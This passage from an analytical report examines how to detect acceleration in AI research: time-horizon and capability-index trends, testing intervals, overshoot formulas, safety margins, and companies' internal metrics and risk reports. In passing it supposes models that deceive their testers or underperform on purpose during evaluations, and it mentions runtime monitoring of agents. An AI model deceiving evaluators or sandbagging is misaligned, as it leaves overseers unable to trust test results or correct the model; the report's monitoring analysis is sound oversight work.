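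That report covered *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update dated 20 November that added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Exponential growth continued for some abilities, but models did worse on judgement than on coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Rapid improvement on tasks with checkable answers is therefore weak evidence about work that can't be scored automatically.

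The March note also tested how much the results depend on METR's modelling choices. It focused on Opus 4.6 because that model was closest to the upper end of what the tasks could measure.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours |
| Rough correction for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
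| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with the same correction | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Changing failures on very short tasks to successes would lower the estimate because those failures flatten the fitted curve. The standard curve assumes that a capable model almost never fails a very short task, so it has to become flatter to fit real models, which sometimes do. A flatter curve also falls more slowly over long tasks, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Other reasonable curves lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 35%. METR had also just corrected a mistake in its method, which lowered some of those estimates by up to 20%.

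The task lengths are also uncertain. METR (2026) reported in January that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the lengths of the rest. According to the March note, 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks with the longest estimates are probably shorter than estimated, because a task is more likely to be in that group if its length was overestimated. The correction in the table is meant to account for this, but METR considers its size very uncertain.

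The 40% drop from restricting the analysis to private tasks mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can matter, because Opus 4.6 did especially well on five public machine-learning problems. A model could have memorised public tasks, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on them, and METR thinks the high scores are genuine.

Most of these results fall within METR's published margins of error, which often span a factor of two in either direction. The corrections matter more for the trend than for any single model, because most of them lower the newest estimates and leave older ones nearly unchanged. At a doubling time of four months, the difference between 12 hours and 7 hours 11 minutes equals about three months of progress, which an analyst could mistake for a change in pace.

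The capability index and the time horizon broadly agree. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their original index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. They estimated frontier progress at 0.55 index units a year, which corresponds to the time horizon doubling about every four months. The agreement is reassuring, though both scales lean towards tasks with answers a program can check.

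### Google DeepMind's General Capability Index

Google DeepMind has used a measure of this kind, its General Capability Index, to examine whether AI is speeding up AI development. The index covers 123 models and 92 benchmarks. The company found that the index had risen steadily by about 0.1 points a month and that Gemini 4 Argon scored above this trend. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", meaning no marked speed-up of the whole process, as opposed to individual steps such as writing code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that the company attributed Argon's high score to more computing power and organisational investment.

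A steady line is reasonable evidence against a large, lasting acceleration. It is weaker evidence about what AI contributes, because the index measures the total rate of progress and AI is only one input. Suppose the index rises by 0.1 points a month, half from growing computing power and half from research. If AI made researchers 50% faster, but each new idea took 50% more work to find, the index would still rise by 0.1 points a month, even though progress would have slowed without AI.

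Argon's score is hard to interpret for a related reason. One model above the line could be a fluke, the effect of a bigger training run or the start of an acceleration. Ho and colleagues offer a way to check the second explanation. They model capability as

C = k log F + b,

where F is the computing power used in training, k is how much capability rises with it, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms. On their scale, k averaged 0.168 across three generations of Meta's Llama models. If a model were 0.1 units above the trend, extra computing power could explain all of it only if the developer had used about 1.8 times as much as the trend would predict. But k ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 between generations, so the answer could be anywhere from 1.6 to 2.3 times. Google knows how much computing power it used for Argon and its predecessors. If it published those figures along with its index,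 outsiders could judge whether the explanation is large enough to account for the score.

Epoch AI's scores don't resolve the matter. Mantell and Stewart report that Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 157 in early September, nine points below Argon. Part of this apparent jump reflects the type of model rather than six weeks of progress, because Flash is Google's cheaper line. The company has also given a different impression since. The News International reported that in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. He may have been describing newer models than those in the October report.

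A study of Anthropic reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Google's. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. The estimate relies partly on the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

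Public scores at the frontier don't clearly show a doubling. If Epoch AI's reference point is the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best score rose by 20 points in the 14 months before GPT-5 and by 19 in the 14 months after it. These averages could hide a recent acceleration. Anthropic could also have sped up by catching up with its competitors, without changing the frontier's rate. Google and Anthropic may have progressed at different rates, so Google's steady line doesn't refute METR's estimate.

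The distinction matters for Anthropic's safety policy. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the policy sets a capability threshold that is met when the overall rate of progress is double the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, believes Anthropic already has. An interval from 1.3 to 3 includes values below and above a doubling, so it is consistent with either view.

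### How long an acceleration stays hidden

Even a real doubling takes time to emerge from the noise. Suppose a capability index has been rising by 0.1 points a month and the rate suddenly doubles to 0.2. After t months, the best model will be 0.1t points above the old trend. If a single reading has a standard error of 0.2, the excess equals two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a result seriously, when

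0.1t = 2 × 0.2, or t = 4 months.

This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that analysts know the old trend exactly. Even then, the reading at four months is as likely to fall below the threshold as above it, so analysts would have only a 50% chance of noticing the change. That chance would rise to 84% at six months and 98% at eight.

Smaller changes take much longer to detect. In the earlier example, research and computing power each provided half of the progress. If AI makes research 50% faster and ideas become no harder to find, total growth rises only from 0.1 to 0.125 points a month. The excess then takes 16 months to reach two standard errors. These figures are illustrative, and Google's index may be more precise. But if its errors are this large, a company's trend could look steady for more than a year while AI was making its researchers 50% faster.

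Ho and colleagues tested detection on simulated data. With realistic noise and every model accelerating, their method usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. Detection time depended far more on noise than on the size of the acceleration. Raising the noise from half the normal level to four times the normal level made detection take about four times as long. Detecting accelerations this quickly also led to false alarms, with the method reporting an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none. The researchers recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

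On real data, their method detected that frontier progress sped up around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, shortly before models that reason at length became common. This 1.95-fold increase was just under their threshold of a doubling. The speed-up also complicates later comparisons, because METR's baseline for Anthropic begins in March 2024 and so covers almost entirely the faster period. Recent progress would look like a much larger acceleration if it were compared with the slower years before that.

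Testing more models can shorten the wait. If a company gave testers four equally advanced models with independent errors, the standard error of their average would be 0.1 instead of 0.2, and the excess from the doubling would reach the threshold after two months. Pooling models from different companies can lengthen the wait. If only one of four companies accelerated, the average excess would grow by 0.025 points a month and take eight months to reach the threshold, twice as long as it would in a series from that company alone. A monitor should therefore keep a separate trend for each developer as well as one for the whole frontier.

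More tests also help if they are hard enough and measure different things. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. Adding tests reduces only the errors that differ between tests, so it can't correct for weak elicitation that lowers every score.

Testing earlier checkpoints lets the monitor take a reading sooner, by up to 42 days in the case of Claude Mythos Preview, but doesn't make the reading more precise. Analysts would have to compare checkpoints with others from a similar stage of development, because mixing unfinished and final versions could hide an acceleration that had already begun.

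A lower alarm threshold would also save time. At one standard error, the doubling in the example would set off the alarm after two months instead of four. But when nothing had changed, about 16% of readings would set it off by chance, compared with about 2% at two standard errors. Even the higher threshold would produce at least one false alarm in about 24% of years with independent monthly readings. An operator could use the lower threshold to decide when to run more tests, and wait for their results before telling a government that progress had sped up.

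## How often to test, and the delay before a change is noticed

Noise in the scores and gaps between tests can each hide a change in AI progress for months. A capability threshold is a level of ability that calls for a planned response, such as stronger safeguards. If a model crosses one the day after a round of tests, the tests can't detect it until the next round.

### What should start a new round of tests

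The simplest trigger for a test is a fixed date. Naver, a South Korean internet company, aims to evaluate its AI systems every three months, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has kept to its schedule. Regular tests also cover older models that have become more capable because somebody built better tools for them. But a change that occurs just after one test goes untested until the next, and if nothing has changed, the tester pays for a round that mostly records noise.

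Naver also tests early if performance has risen sixfold. If ability doubles every four months, the faster of the rates discussed earlier, a sixfold rise takes more than ten months. The quarterly test would almost always come first, so the sixfold rule matters only if performance jumps suddenly.

Another common trigger for testing is a release. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before first deploying it externally. This protects customers but can miss the whole period of internal use, which lasted six weeks for Claude Mythos Preview. How much that matters depends on the risk. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that attackers with few resources usually need wide access to a model before they can do much harm, so tests for that risk can wait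 until close to release. A model may be dangerous earlier if it can act autonomously or deceive its testers, or if a sophisticated attacker would want to steal it.

Developers know in advance when they will use more computing power for training, which gives testers time to prepare. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy called for comprehensive tests after a fourfold rise in "effective compute", a measure that adjusts computing power for better algorithms, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which replaced that version, gives an example in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year. Effective compute then grows ninefold, and a fourfold rise takes less than eight months. A company that counted only computing power would not record a fourfold rise for about 15 months. Raw computing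 power is easier for an outsider to verify, but neither measure counts the capabilities that better tools add after training.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) similarly requires tests if the company fine-tunes a model with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A much smaller amount of well-chosen training could still add a dangerous skill.

Testing each new checkpoint comes closest to catching a change when it happens. Google DeepMind looks for material changes in various checkpoints after post-training, the stage that refines a model's skills. But developers produce too many checkpoints to test each one thoroughly, and better tools can improve a model without a new checkpoint.

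A change in tools or prompting can therefore be reason enough to run a new round of tests. A company knows when it ships a new tool but may not know when a customer finds a better way to use the model. Small changes also happen constantly, so somebody has to decide which ones justify retesting.

Finally, testers can run a quick test often and start a thorough round when the score is high enough. Microsoft does this with benchmarks of general abilities, such as scientific reasoning and software engineering, which it considers precursors of dangerous ones. This approach could miss a dangerous skill in a model trained heavily on biological data, because the model's reasoning score might be ordinary. The Frontier Model Forum adds that an unexpectedly low score can also justify more tests, because the set-up may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

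### How far a model can pass a threshold

Suppose a model's ability doubles every d months, testers run a round every T months, and the results take L months to reach the people who need them. (T and L meant something different in the earlier formula for the total lag.) In the worst case, the model crosses a threshold just after a round. Its ability then grows for T months until the next round and for another L months until anyone hears the result. By then, it has passed the threshold by a factor of

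2^((T + L)/d).

The table gives this factor for a doubling time of four months.

| Interval between rounds | Results take 1 month | Results take 0.1 months (about 3 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9.5 | 8.1 |
| 3 months | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 1 month | 1.41 | 1.21 |
| 1 week (0.25 months) | 1.24 | 1.06 |

If the threshold were a time horizon of 100 hours, with yearly tests and a one-month delay, a model could reach about 950 hours before anyone learned it had crossed the threshold. With quarterly tests and the same delay, it could reach 200 hours.

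Frequent tests help little if reporting is slow. With a one-month delay, even hourly tests would leave a possible overshoot of 19%. An operator that already tests weekly can reduce the overshoot from 24% to 6% by reporting in three days instead of a month. An operator that tests once a year gains far more from testing more often than from reporting faster.

These factors are worst cases. If the crossing is equally likely at any time between two rounds, the median factor with a one-month delay is about 3.4 for yearly tests and 1.5 for quarterly ones. But the formula assumes that testers already have access to the model. An outsider who had to wait 42 days for access, as with Mythos Preview, could face a factor of about 2.5 with quarterly tests.

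The formula also assumes smooth growth, but models improve in steps. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking. If a new model jumps ahead by that much and its predecessor was just below a threshold, the new model could exceed the threshold by a factor of 3.4 as soon as it exists. Testing the old model more often would not reveal this. Testing each important checkpoint is therefore a better way to catch sudden jumps than shortening a fixed interval.

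### When a test misses the ability

Even a well-timed test can fail to detect an ability. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this possibility. It places every test on a single scale, according to how dangerous an ability the test can detect. The "test sensitivity" at each level of the scale describes how well the tests detect that level of danger. The testers estimate a model's danger as the highest level that any test detects.

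This estimate can be too low but never too high, because the model rules out false alarms. Suppose the true danger has risen from a threshold y* to a higher level y, and the sensitivity in between is a constant k. The chance that the tests have detected the crossing is

1 − e^(−k(y − y*)).

In one example, danger is scored from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and danger rises by one level per time step. With a sensitivity of 2, testers who detect the crossing do so after half a step on average. With a sensitivity of 0.5, they take 1.5 steps on average and have a just under 10% chance of missing the crossing altogether. If a step lasted four months, the less sensitive tests would add four months to the delay, which is more than an operator would cut from it by testing every week instead of every quarter.

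In this model, repeating a weak test doesn't solve the problem, because an unchanged test gives the same result for a level of danger it has already covered. Only tests of newly reached levels add information. Real scores vary from run to run, so repetition has some value, but it can't reveal a skill that the test doesn't measure.

The results also depend on where the sensitive tests are on the scale. If sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6, just past the threshold, the chance of missing the crossing rises to about 40% for the weaker set of tests and from almost zero to about 10% for the stronger one. If the threshold itself lies in the poorly tested range, both sets miss the crossing more than 80% of the time. If testers put nearly all their effort above level 6, they badly underestimate the danger as it approaches the threshold and detect the crossing about one step later than with even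 coverage.

Bova and colleagues describe two ways testing can fail. Estimates can fall further below the true level of danger, which they call bias, or testers can take longer to notice that a model has crossed a threshold. They attribute both failures to uncertainty about how capabilities will develop and to competition between AI companies. In one simulation, commercial pressure reduces investment in new tests. Early investment keeps estimates accurate for a while, but then models become too capable for the tests to measure, and the error rises suddenly just past the threshold. A monitor's good record on past models is therefore weak evidence that its tests will work on the next one.

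They recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the estimated frontier and tests for more severe dangers. Testers who look only near the frontier base each new test on earlier estimates, so if those estimates were too low, the new tests will also be set too low. Testers who look only for a distant threshold don't see danger building up, so a government might have no time to prepare, or might cut the testing budget because nothing seemed to be happening.

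Cuts like these also leave fewer good tests, which can make danger seem to rise more slowly than it does. A monitor should therefore publish both its results and how much testing it did, so readers can judge whether a slowdown is real.

The numbers in this model are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues doubt that its assumptions hold in practice. A single scale of severity can't describe an AI model that is excellent at hacking and poor at biology. They also concluded that evaluation results like those published by Apollo Research and METR could not easily be converted into sensitivities. The paper is more useful for deciding where to add tests than for predicting how long detection will take.

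### Early warnings and safety margins

Companies can allow for capability growth between rounds of testing by setting an alert threshold below the dangerous level. Google DeepMind does this, and uses "early warning evaluations" to estimate how close a model is to a critical capability level.

The overshoot formula gives the margin needed between the alert threshold and the critical level. With quarterly tests, a one-month reporting delay and a four-month doubling time, ability can double before anyone hears about it, so the alert threshold should be half the critical level. For a critical level of a 100-hour time horizon, that is 50 hours. The threshold would have to drop to about 35 hours if the company also needed two months to build safeguards, and to about 18 hours if the tests might also understate the model's ability by half.

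Faster progress requires a larger margin. If the doubling time fell from four months to two, the 50-hour alert threshold would have to drop to 25 hours. Google DeepMind says it may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if progress makes its "safety buffer" inadequate. It may also change an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level. This is a reasonable response to a false alarm, but several such changes could use up the margin. Outsiders would need a record of each change to tell whether that was happening.

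OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a safety margin that doesn't require a growth forecast. The company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It also treats the result of a single elicitation attempt as a lower bound on a model's ability. This approach means some models get safeguards they don't need, which will happen more often as tests saturate. The EU's Code of Practice also calls for a safety margin that accounts for gaps in a company's evaluations, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

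The policies differ in what they schedule, and several of the fixed intervals apply to reports instead of tests.

| Company | Events that call for a test or report | Regular timing |
|---|---|---|
| Naver | Sixfold rise in performance | Tests every 3 months |
| Microsoft | Four stages of development; heavy fine-tuning | Screening tests at least every 6 months |
| Google DeepMind | First external deployment; material rise in capability | "As appropriate" throughout development |
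| OpenAI | Updated model; reason to think its risk has changed | Decision every 6 months on whether to update a model's report |
| Anthropic | Public release of a significantly more capable model; discovery that an internal model is significantly riskier | Risk report every 3 to 6 months |

Microsoft screens models during and after pre-training (the first, general stage of training), after post-training, and before deployment. It tests them again every six months to catch later gains from fine-tuning and tools. If a model has frontier abilities, testers then assess it more deeply and try to bring out its best performance.

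Anthropic can use information up to 30 days old in a risk report. If the company started using a model just after the cut-off date for one report, it could take up to seven months for the model to appear in the next. If ability doubled every four months, it could grow 3.4-fold in that time. To shorten the delay, Anthropic promises a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of serious misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed. But the 30 days start when the company reaches that conclusion, which may be well after its staff begin using the model.

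OpenAI can skip an update if a model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if the company plans to release a more capable one in less than a month. It runs lighter tests "from time to time", so outsiders have no date to check. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing a new version of its Preparedness Framework, a companion policy, so its practice may have changed.

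Outsiders can't easily judge whether any of these margins is large enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave twelve companies a median score of 17% for how their policies analyse and evaluate risk. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Those scores predate the 2026 policies, but outsiders still have this difficulty wherever a company promises to keep risk "acceptable" without giving a measurable limit.

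### What a round of tests costs

The Frontier Model Forum describes three types of assessment. It gives no prices, and it gives durations for only the first two. Comparing a new model with earlier ones on mostly automated benchmarks takes days. A "bottleneck assessment" checks for a specific skill that experts consider a barrier to serious harm, such as laboratory technique. This takes a few days to a couple of weeks for a model close to a threshold. A "threat simulation" covers a large part of an attack, for example by comparing how beginners do with and without the model. The Forum calls these studies extremely resource-intensive and suggests running them periodically to assess the overall risk from AI, not for every model.

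Figures from earlier tests allow a rough estimate of the computing cost. A round of METR's time-horizon test takes about 1,840 attempts (eight at each of 230 tasks). Such a round would cost between about $1,800 and $92,000 at the $1 to $50 per task that Mercor allowed in its accounting test. At the higher rate, quarterly rounds would cost $368,000 a year for each model, and weekly rounds about $4.8 million. Some tests are much cheaper. Ten attempts at a long simulated attack would cost about $850 at AISI's price of about $85 each.

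Staff time may be a tighter limit. If five people spent two weeks on each thorough round, four rounds a year would take 200 working days, or about one full-time job. Weekly rounds would overlap and take 2,600 working days a year, or about twelve full-time jobs.

The operator pays for human baselines, the timed attempts by skilled people, once per set of tasks, not once per round. If a million-dollar set lasted a year, it would add about $83,000 to each monthly round or $19,000 to each weekly one. But a set that testers use every week is more likely to leak and may need replacing sooner.

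### A tiered schedule

Because tests differ so much in cost, an operator could run the cheap ones often and save the expensive ones for when they are most likely to matter.

| Tier | When to run it | What it includes | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | Every checkpoint that staff start to use; every major change in tools | Automated tasks that current models often fail | Hours to days |
| Full test | Unusual score on the screen; before release; at least every 3 months | Difficult private tasks, strong elicitation and expert review | Up to 2 weeks |
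| Expert study | Full test close to a threshold; otherwise about once a year | People attempting realistic tasks with and without the model | Months |

The screen needs tasks that still distinguish between the best models. Microsoft only uses benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%. A screen of 50 tasks, with four attempts at each task and a cost of $5 per attempt, would cost $1,000. Running it on 50 checkpoints a year would cost $50,000.

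The alarm level determines how many full tests follow. If the alarm is set at one standard error above the expected score, chance alone would cause about eight unnecessary full tests among 50 unchanged checkpoints. At two standard errors, it would cause about one, but the screen would miss more real improvements.

The quarterly full test limits the damage from those misses. Suppose ability doubles every four months and the operator needs 0.6 months (about 18 days) to complete and report a full test. If the screen catches a dangerous checkpoint at once, ability can grow by about 11% before the result arrives. If the screen misses it, ability can grow by a factor of about 1.9 before the next quarterly test is reported. If the scheduled full test were yearly instead, that factor would be about 8.9.

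The operator could not wait for a four-month expert study before deciding whether a new model needs safeguards, because ability could double before the study ended. It would have to recommend precautions based on the full test, then use the study to decide whether to keep them.

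## What companies can report about their own development

A test measures a model that already exists, so it reveals little about how soon a better one will follow. A company's internal records can give earlier warning. If its researchers run three times as many experiments as they did six months ago, or hand most of their work to AI agents, the next model may arrive sooner than the trend in test scores suggests.

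Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) adds that benchmarks may miss automation's wider effects, such as whether it speeds up capabilities research more than safety research. The abilities that matter for AI research are also "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment and colleagues).

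Even a company's test scores are more informative to outsiders if they include internal models. Mowshowitz notes that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. Its internal models' scores don't fit that account. Adding the recent internal models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier pace.

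### Records that could show the pace

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, suggests how to fill the gap it found in real-time indicators. Companies could track:

- the number and length of experiments that AI agents run;
- the share of code and experiments that AI writes;
- the agents' error rates;
- the kinds of research problem that staff delegate to them.

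RAND considers the leading companies best placed to report on their own development, because most of the data is proprietary and outsiders would have to guess at it from indirect signs. It suggests companies agree on standard formats now, even if they keep the data private at first. A company that publishes alone may help its competitors or attract regulators' attention, so RAND suggests some coordination may be necessary.

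In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop that produced a longer list, including how a company divides its spending between staff and computing power, whom it hires, and how far its internal models are ahead of its released ones. They point out that such records may lag benchmarks, since a model gains a skill before staff learn to rely on it. But the records describe real work, which benchmarks only imitate.

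One record that comes early is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training:

loss = −(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ),

where N is the number of words in the text and p(wᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model with a loss of 2.0 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely words. At 1.9, it is choosing among 6.7.

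OpenAI published its loss trend in November 2026, and Anthropic followed on 4 December. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that companies rarely share this kind of data, and that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss doesn't cover reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. A company that improved only this later stage could build much more capable models while its loss curve stayed flat.

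In September, OpenAI also reported that its researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments (*Research acceleration*, 2026). *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company's agents did three days of work for every day of work by its human researchers. OpenAI cautioned that overall progress would probably not increase as fast as these measures, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

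OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) added the cost of agents relative to staff and the company's own version of Epoch AI's index. The results varied widely by task, so a single average would hide which kinds of work still hold researchers up. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running trained models).

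### Anthropic's September measurements

Anthropic published the most detailed account of its method, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, on 17 September 2026. It covers AI's share of research and development, the oversight of AI agents, and the allocation of computing power. Reuters reported that the company would publish the measures regularly (*Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, 2026).

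IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic built the first measure:

1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents.
2. It grouped them into 542 nodes at several levels of detail, of which 378 were the most specific types of task.
3. Claude studied how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed.
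4. A separate Claude model rated the degree of automation on a six-level scale devised by Epoch AI.

The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. Anthropic concluded that Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. At least 90% of the work involved collaboration with Claude or a higher level of automation, and none of it was fully autonomous.

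The computing measure covers a single week, 13 to 20 July. *Anthropic стверджує, що Клод керує 26% її досліджень та розробок* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report, puts the share of computing power that went to safety at 6% to 12%, depending on the type of research. Anthropic cautions that this share doesn't represent its whole safety effort, because safety research often needs less computing power than training a frontier model.

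One week may also be unusual. Suppose a company's safety research uses 8 units of computing power every week. Its share would be 10% in a week when the company used 80 units in total, but under 7% when a large training run raised the total to 120. A continuous series would show whether the company had cut its safety research or only started a training run.

The third measure, agent oversight, is a form of runtime monitoring. In August, Anthropic's real-time monitor blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions.

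### How reliable the 26% figure is

Chance contributes little error. Even if the 378 specific task types are the only independent observations, the standard error is about 2.3 percentage points. Mistakes by the Claude judge could matter more. If q is the true share of work that Claude leads, s is the chance that the judge recognises such work, and f is the chance that it wrongly puts other work in the same class, the reported share is

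sq + f(1 − q).

With q = 20%, s = 90% and f = 10%, the reported share would be 26%. The February figure of less than 1% is some evidence against errors this large, because a judge that misclassified 10% of other work would have reported about 10%. But the judge may make more mistakes now, because much more of the work is close to the line between collaboration and leadership. Epoch AI has found that models prefer their own output to better human work, and a Claude judge might similarly give Claude too much credit.

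The result also depends on how tasks are weighted. If Claude led 26 of 100 tasks, but those took two hours each and the others took eight, it would have led only about 8% of the work, measured in hours. A company therefore needs to publish its weights with the result and keep them fixed.

Deciding who "leads" a project also takes judgement. A researcher might choose the problem, reject two bad plans and then let Claude work for a week. One rater could say Claude led, while another could say the researcher did, because the researcher's choices determined whether the week was useful. Anthropic reports that Claude is still much weaker at choosing goals than at carrying out a well-specified experiment.

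Two readings from one company don't establish a trend. RAND suggests that planners should rethink longer forecasts if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. A straight line through Anthropic's two figures reaches 50% in February 2027, while an S-shaped curve, which is common when people adopt a technology, reaches it in late October 2026. More monthly readings would help show which fits better, and similar figures from other companies would show whether Anthropic is typical.

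### AI-written code and Google DeepMind's two accounts

Companies can easily count the code their engineers produce, but the count is a poor measure of research speed. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Kwa, a researcher at METR, considers what happens if the rest of a researcher's job is a strict bottleneck. Suppose coding takes up a share c of the working time and AI makes it s times as fast. If each result still needs the same amount of code and of other work, research speeds up by a factor of

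1 / (c/s + 1 − c).

If coding takes half the time, even instant coding can only double the number of results, and the amount of code would also only double if each result needed as much code as before. An eightfold rise in code would then require coding to have taken at least 87.5% of the time. More likely, engineers now write more code for each result, some of it for tools and repairs that they would previously have skipped. Not all of Kwa's colleagues accept his assumptions.

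The same formula helps explain Google DeepMind's figures. In October 2026, the company reported that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. It saw no significant overall speed-up, citing the steady rise of its General Capability Index. In November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive there, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

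Both statements could be true. If coding took 30% of researchers' time and AI made it five times as fast, research would speed up by about 32%. An executive could fairly call that a major factor. But if research accounts for only half of the index's growth, as in the earlier example, the speedup would take about two years to stand out from the noise. However, executives have reasons to sound impressive in interviews, and companies have reasons to sound reassuring in safety reports. Public evidence isn't enough to tell which account is closer to the truth.

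The companies' headline figures can't be ranked, partly because "steer or contribute" in the 88% figure could mean anything from writing one sentence of instructions to writing half the code. Google might count a change as steered by a person when Anthropic would count the same work as led by Claude.

| Company | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI research and development work | Claude led 26% in August |
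| Google DeepMind | Code changes | About 12% needed no human steering or contribution |
| OpenAI | Days of research work | Agents did three for each human day |

If every day of work counted equally, OpenAI's ratio would mean that agents did 75% of the work. That is nearly three times Anthropic's figure, but the difference could come entirely from the definitions.

### METR's review of a risk report

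Companies can go wrong when they judge their own evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, for example, Anthropic concluded, mainly from its survey of 16 staff, that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines that survey. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the result would have been the same whether sixteen people each put the chance at 49% or at 1%.

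Five of the 16 at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but noted that following up only with people who gave worrying answers could bias the result.

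The wording could have had the same effect, because Anthropic introduced the survey as a main input to its decision on the model's risk level and labelled the key table as covering capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR was also sceptical that people can judge how much AI affects their work, because of its own experiments with software developers.

METR found gaps in the argument as well. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other dangerous fields without justifying this. It also assumed that risk was low as long as AI could not fully automate research. But progress could still accelerate enormously if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only set the direction.

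METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on people having used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a key field. The second kind of evidence doesn't exist for internal models, where a company's own case matters most.

Anthropic had given METR the survey questions, details of the follow-up and other private material for the review. METR expected the company to correct the statement about the missing answer in response to its criticism, so it dropped that objection and a minor one from an updated version of the review. It kept its objections to the survey's design and to the reasoning. METR recommended finer answer options, neutral wording and a larger sample, along with earlier indicators such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on research.

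Anthropic redacted nothing, but it had the right to veto publication. The review was also slow. It began on 6 March, ten days after staff started using an early version of the stronger Mythos Preview, and METR published it on 8 May.

METR's later study of Anthropic used much better data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the study, interviewed about 15 employees, and saw figures on staffing, training compute and the performance of unreleased models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. But the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks.

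Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted some of the material, according to METR to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could at least disclose that there were redactions and which of its findings depended on them.

### The company as provider

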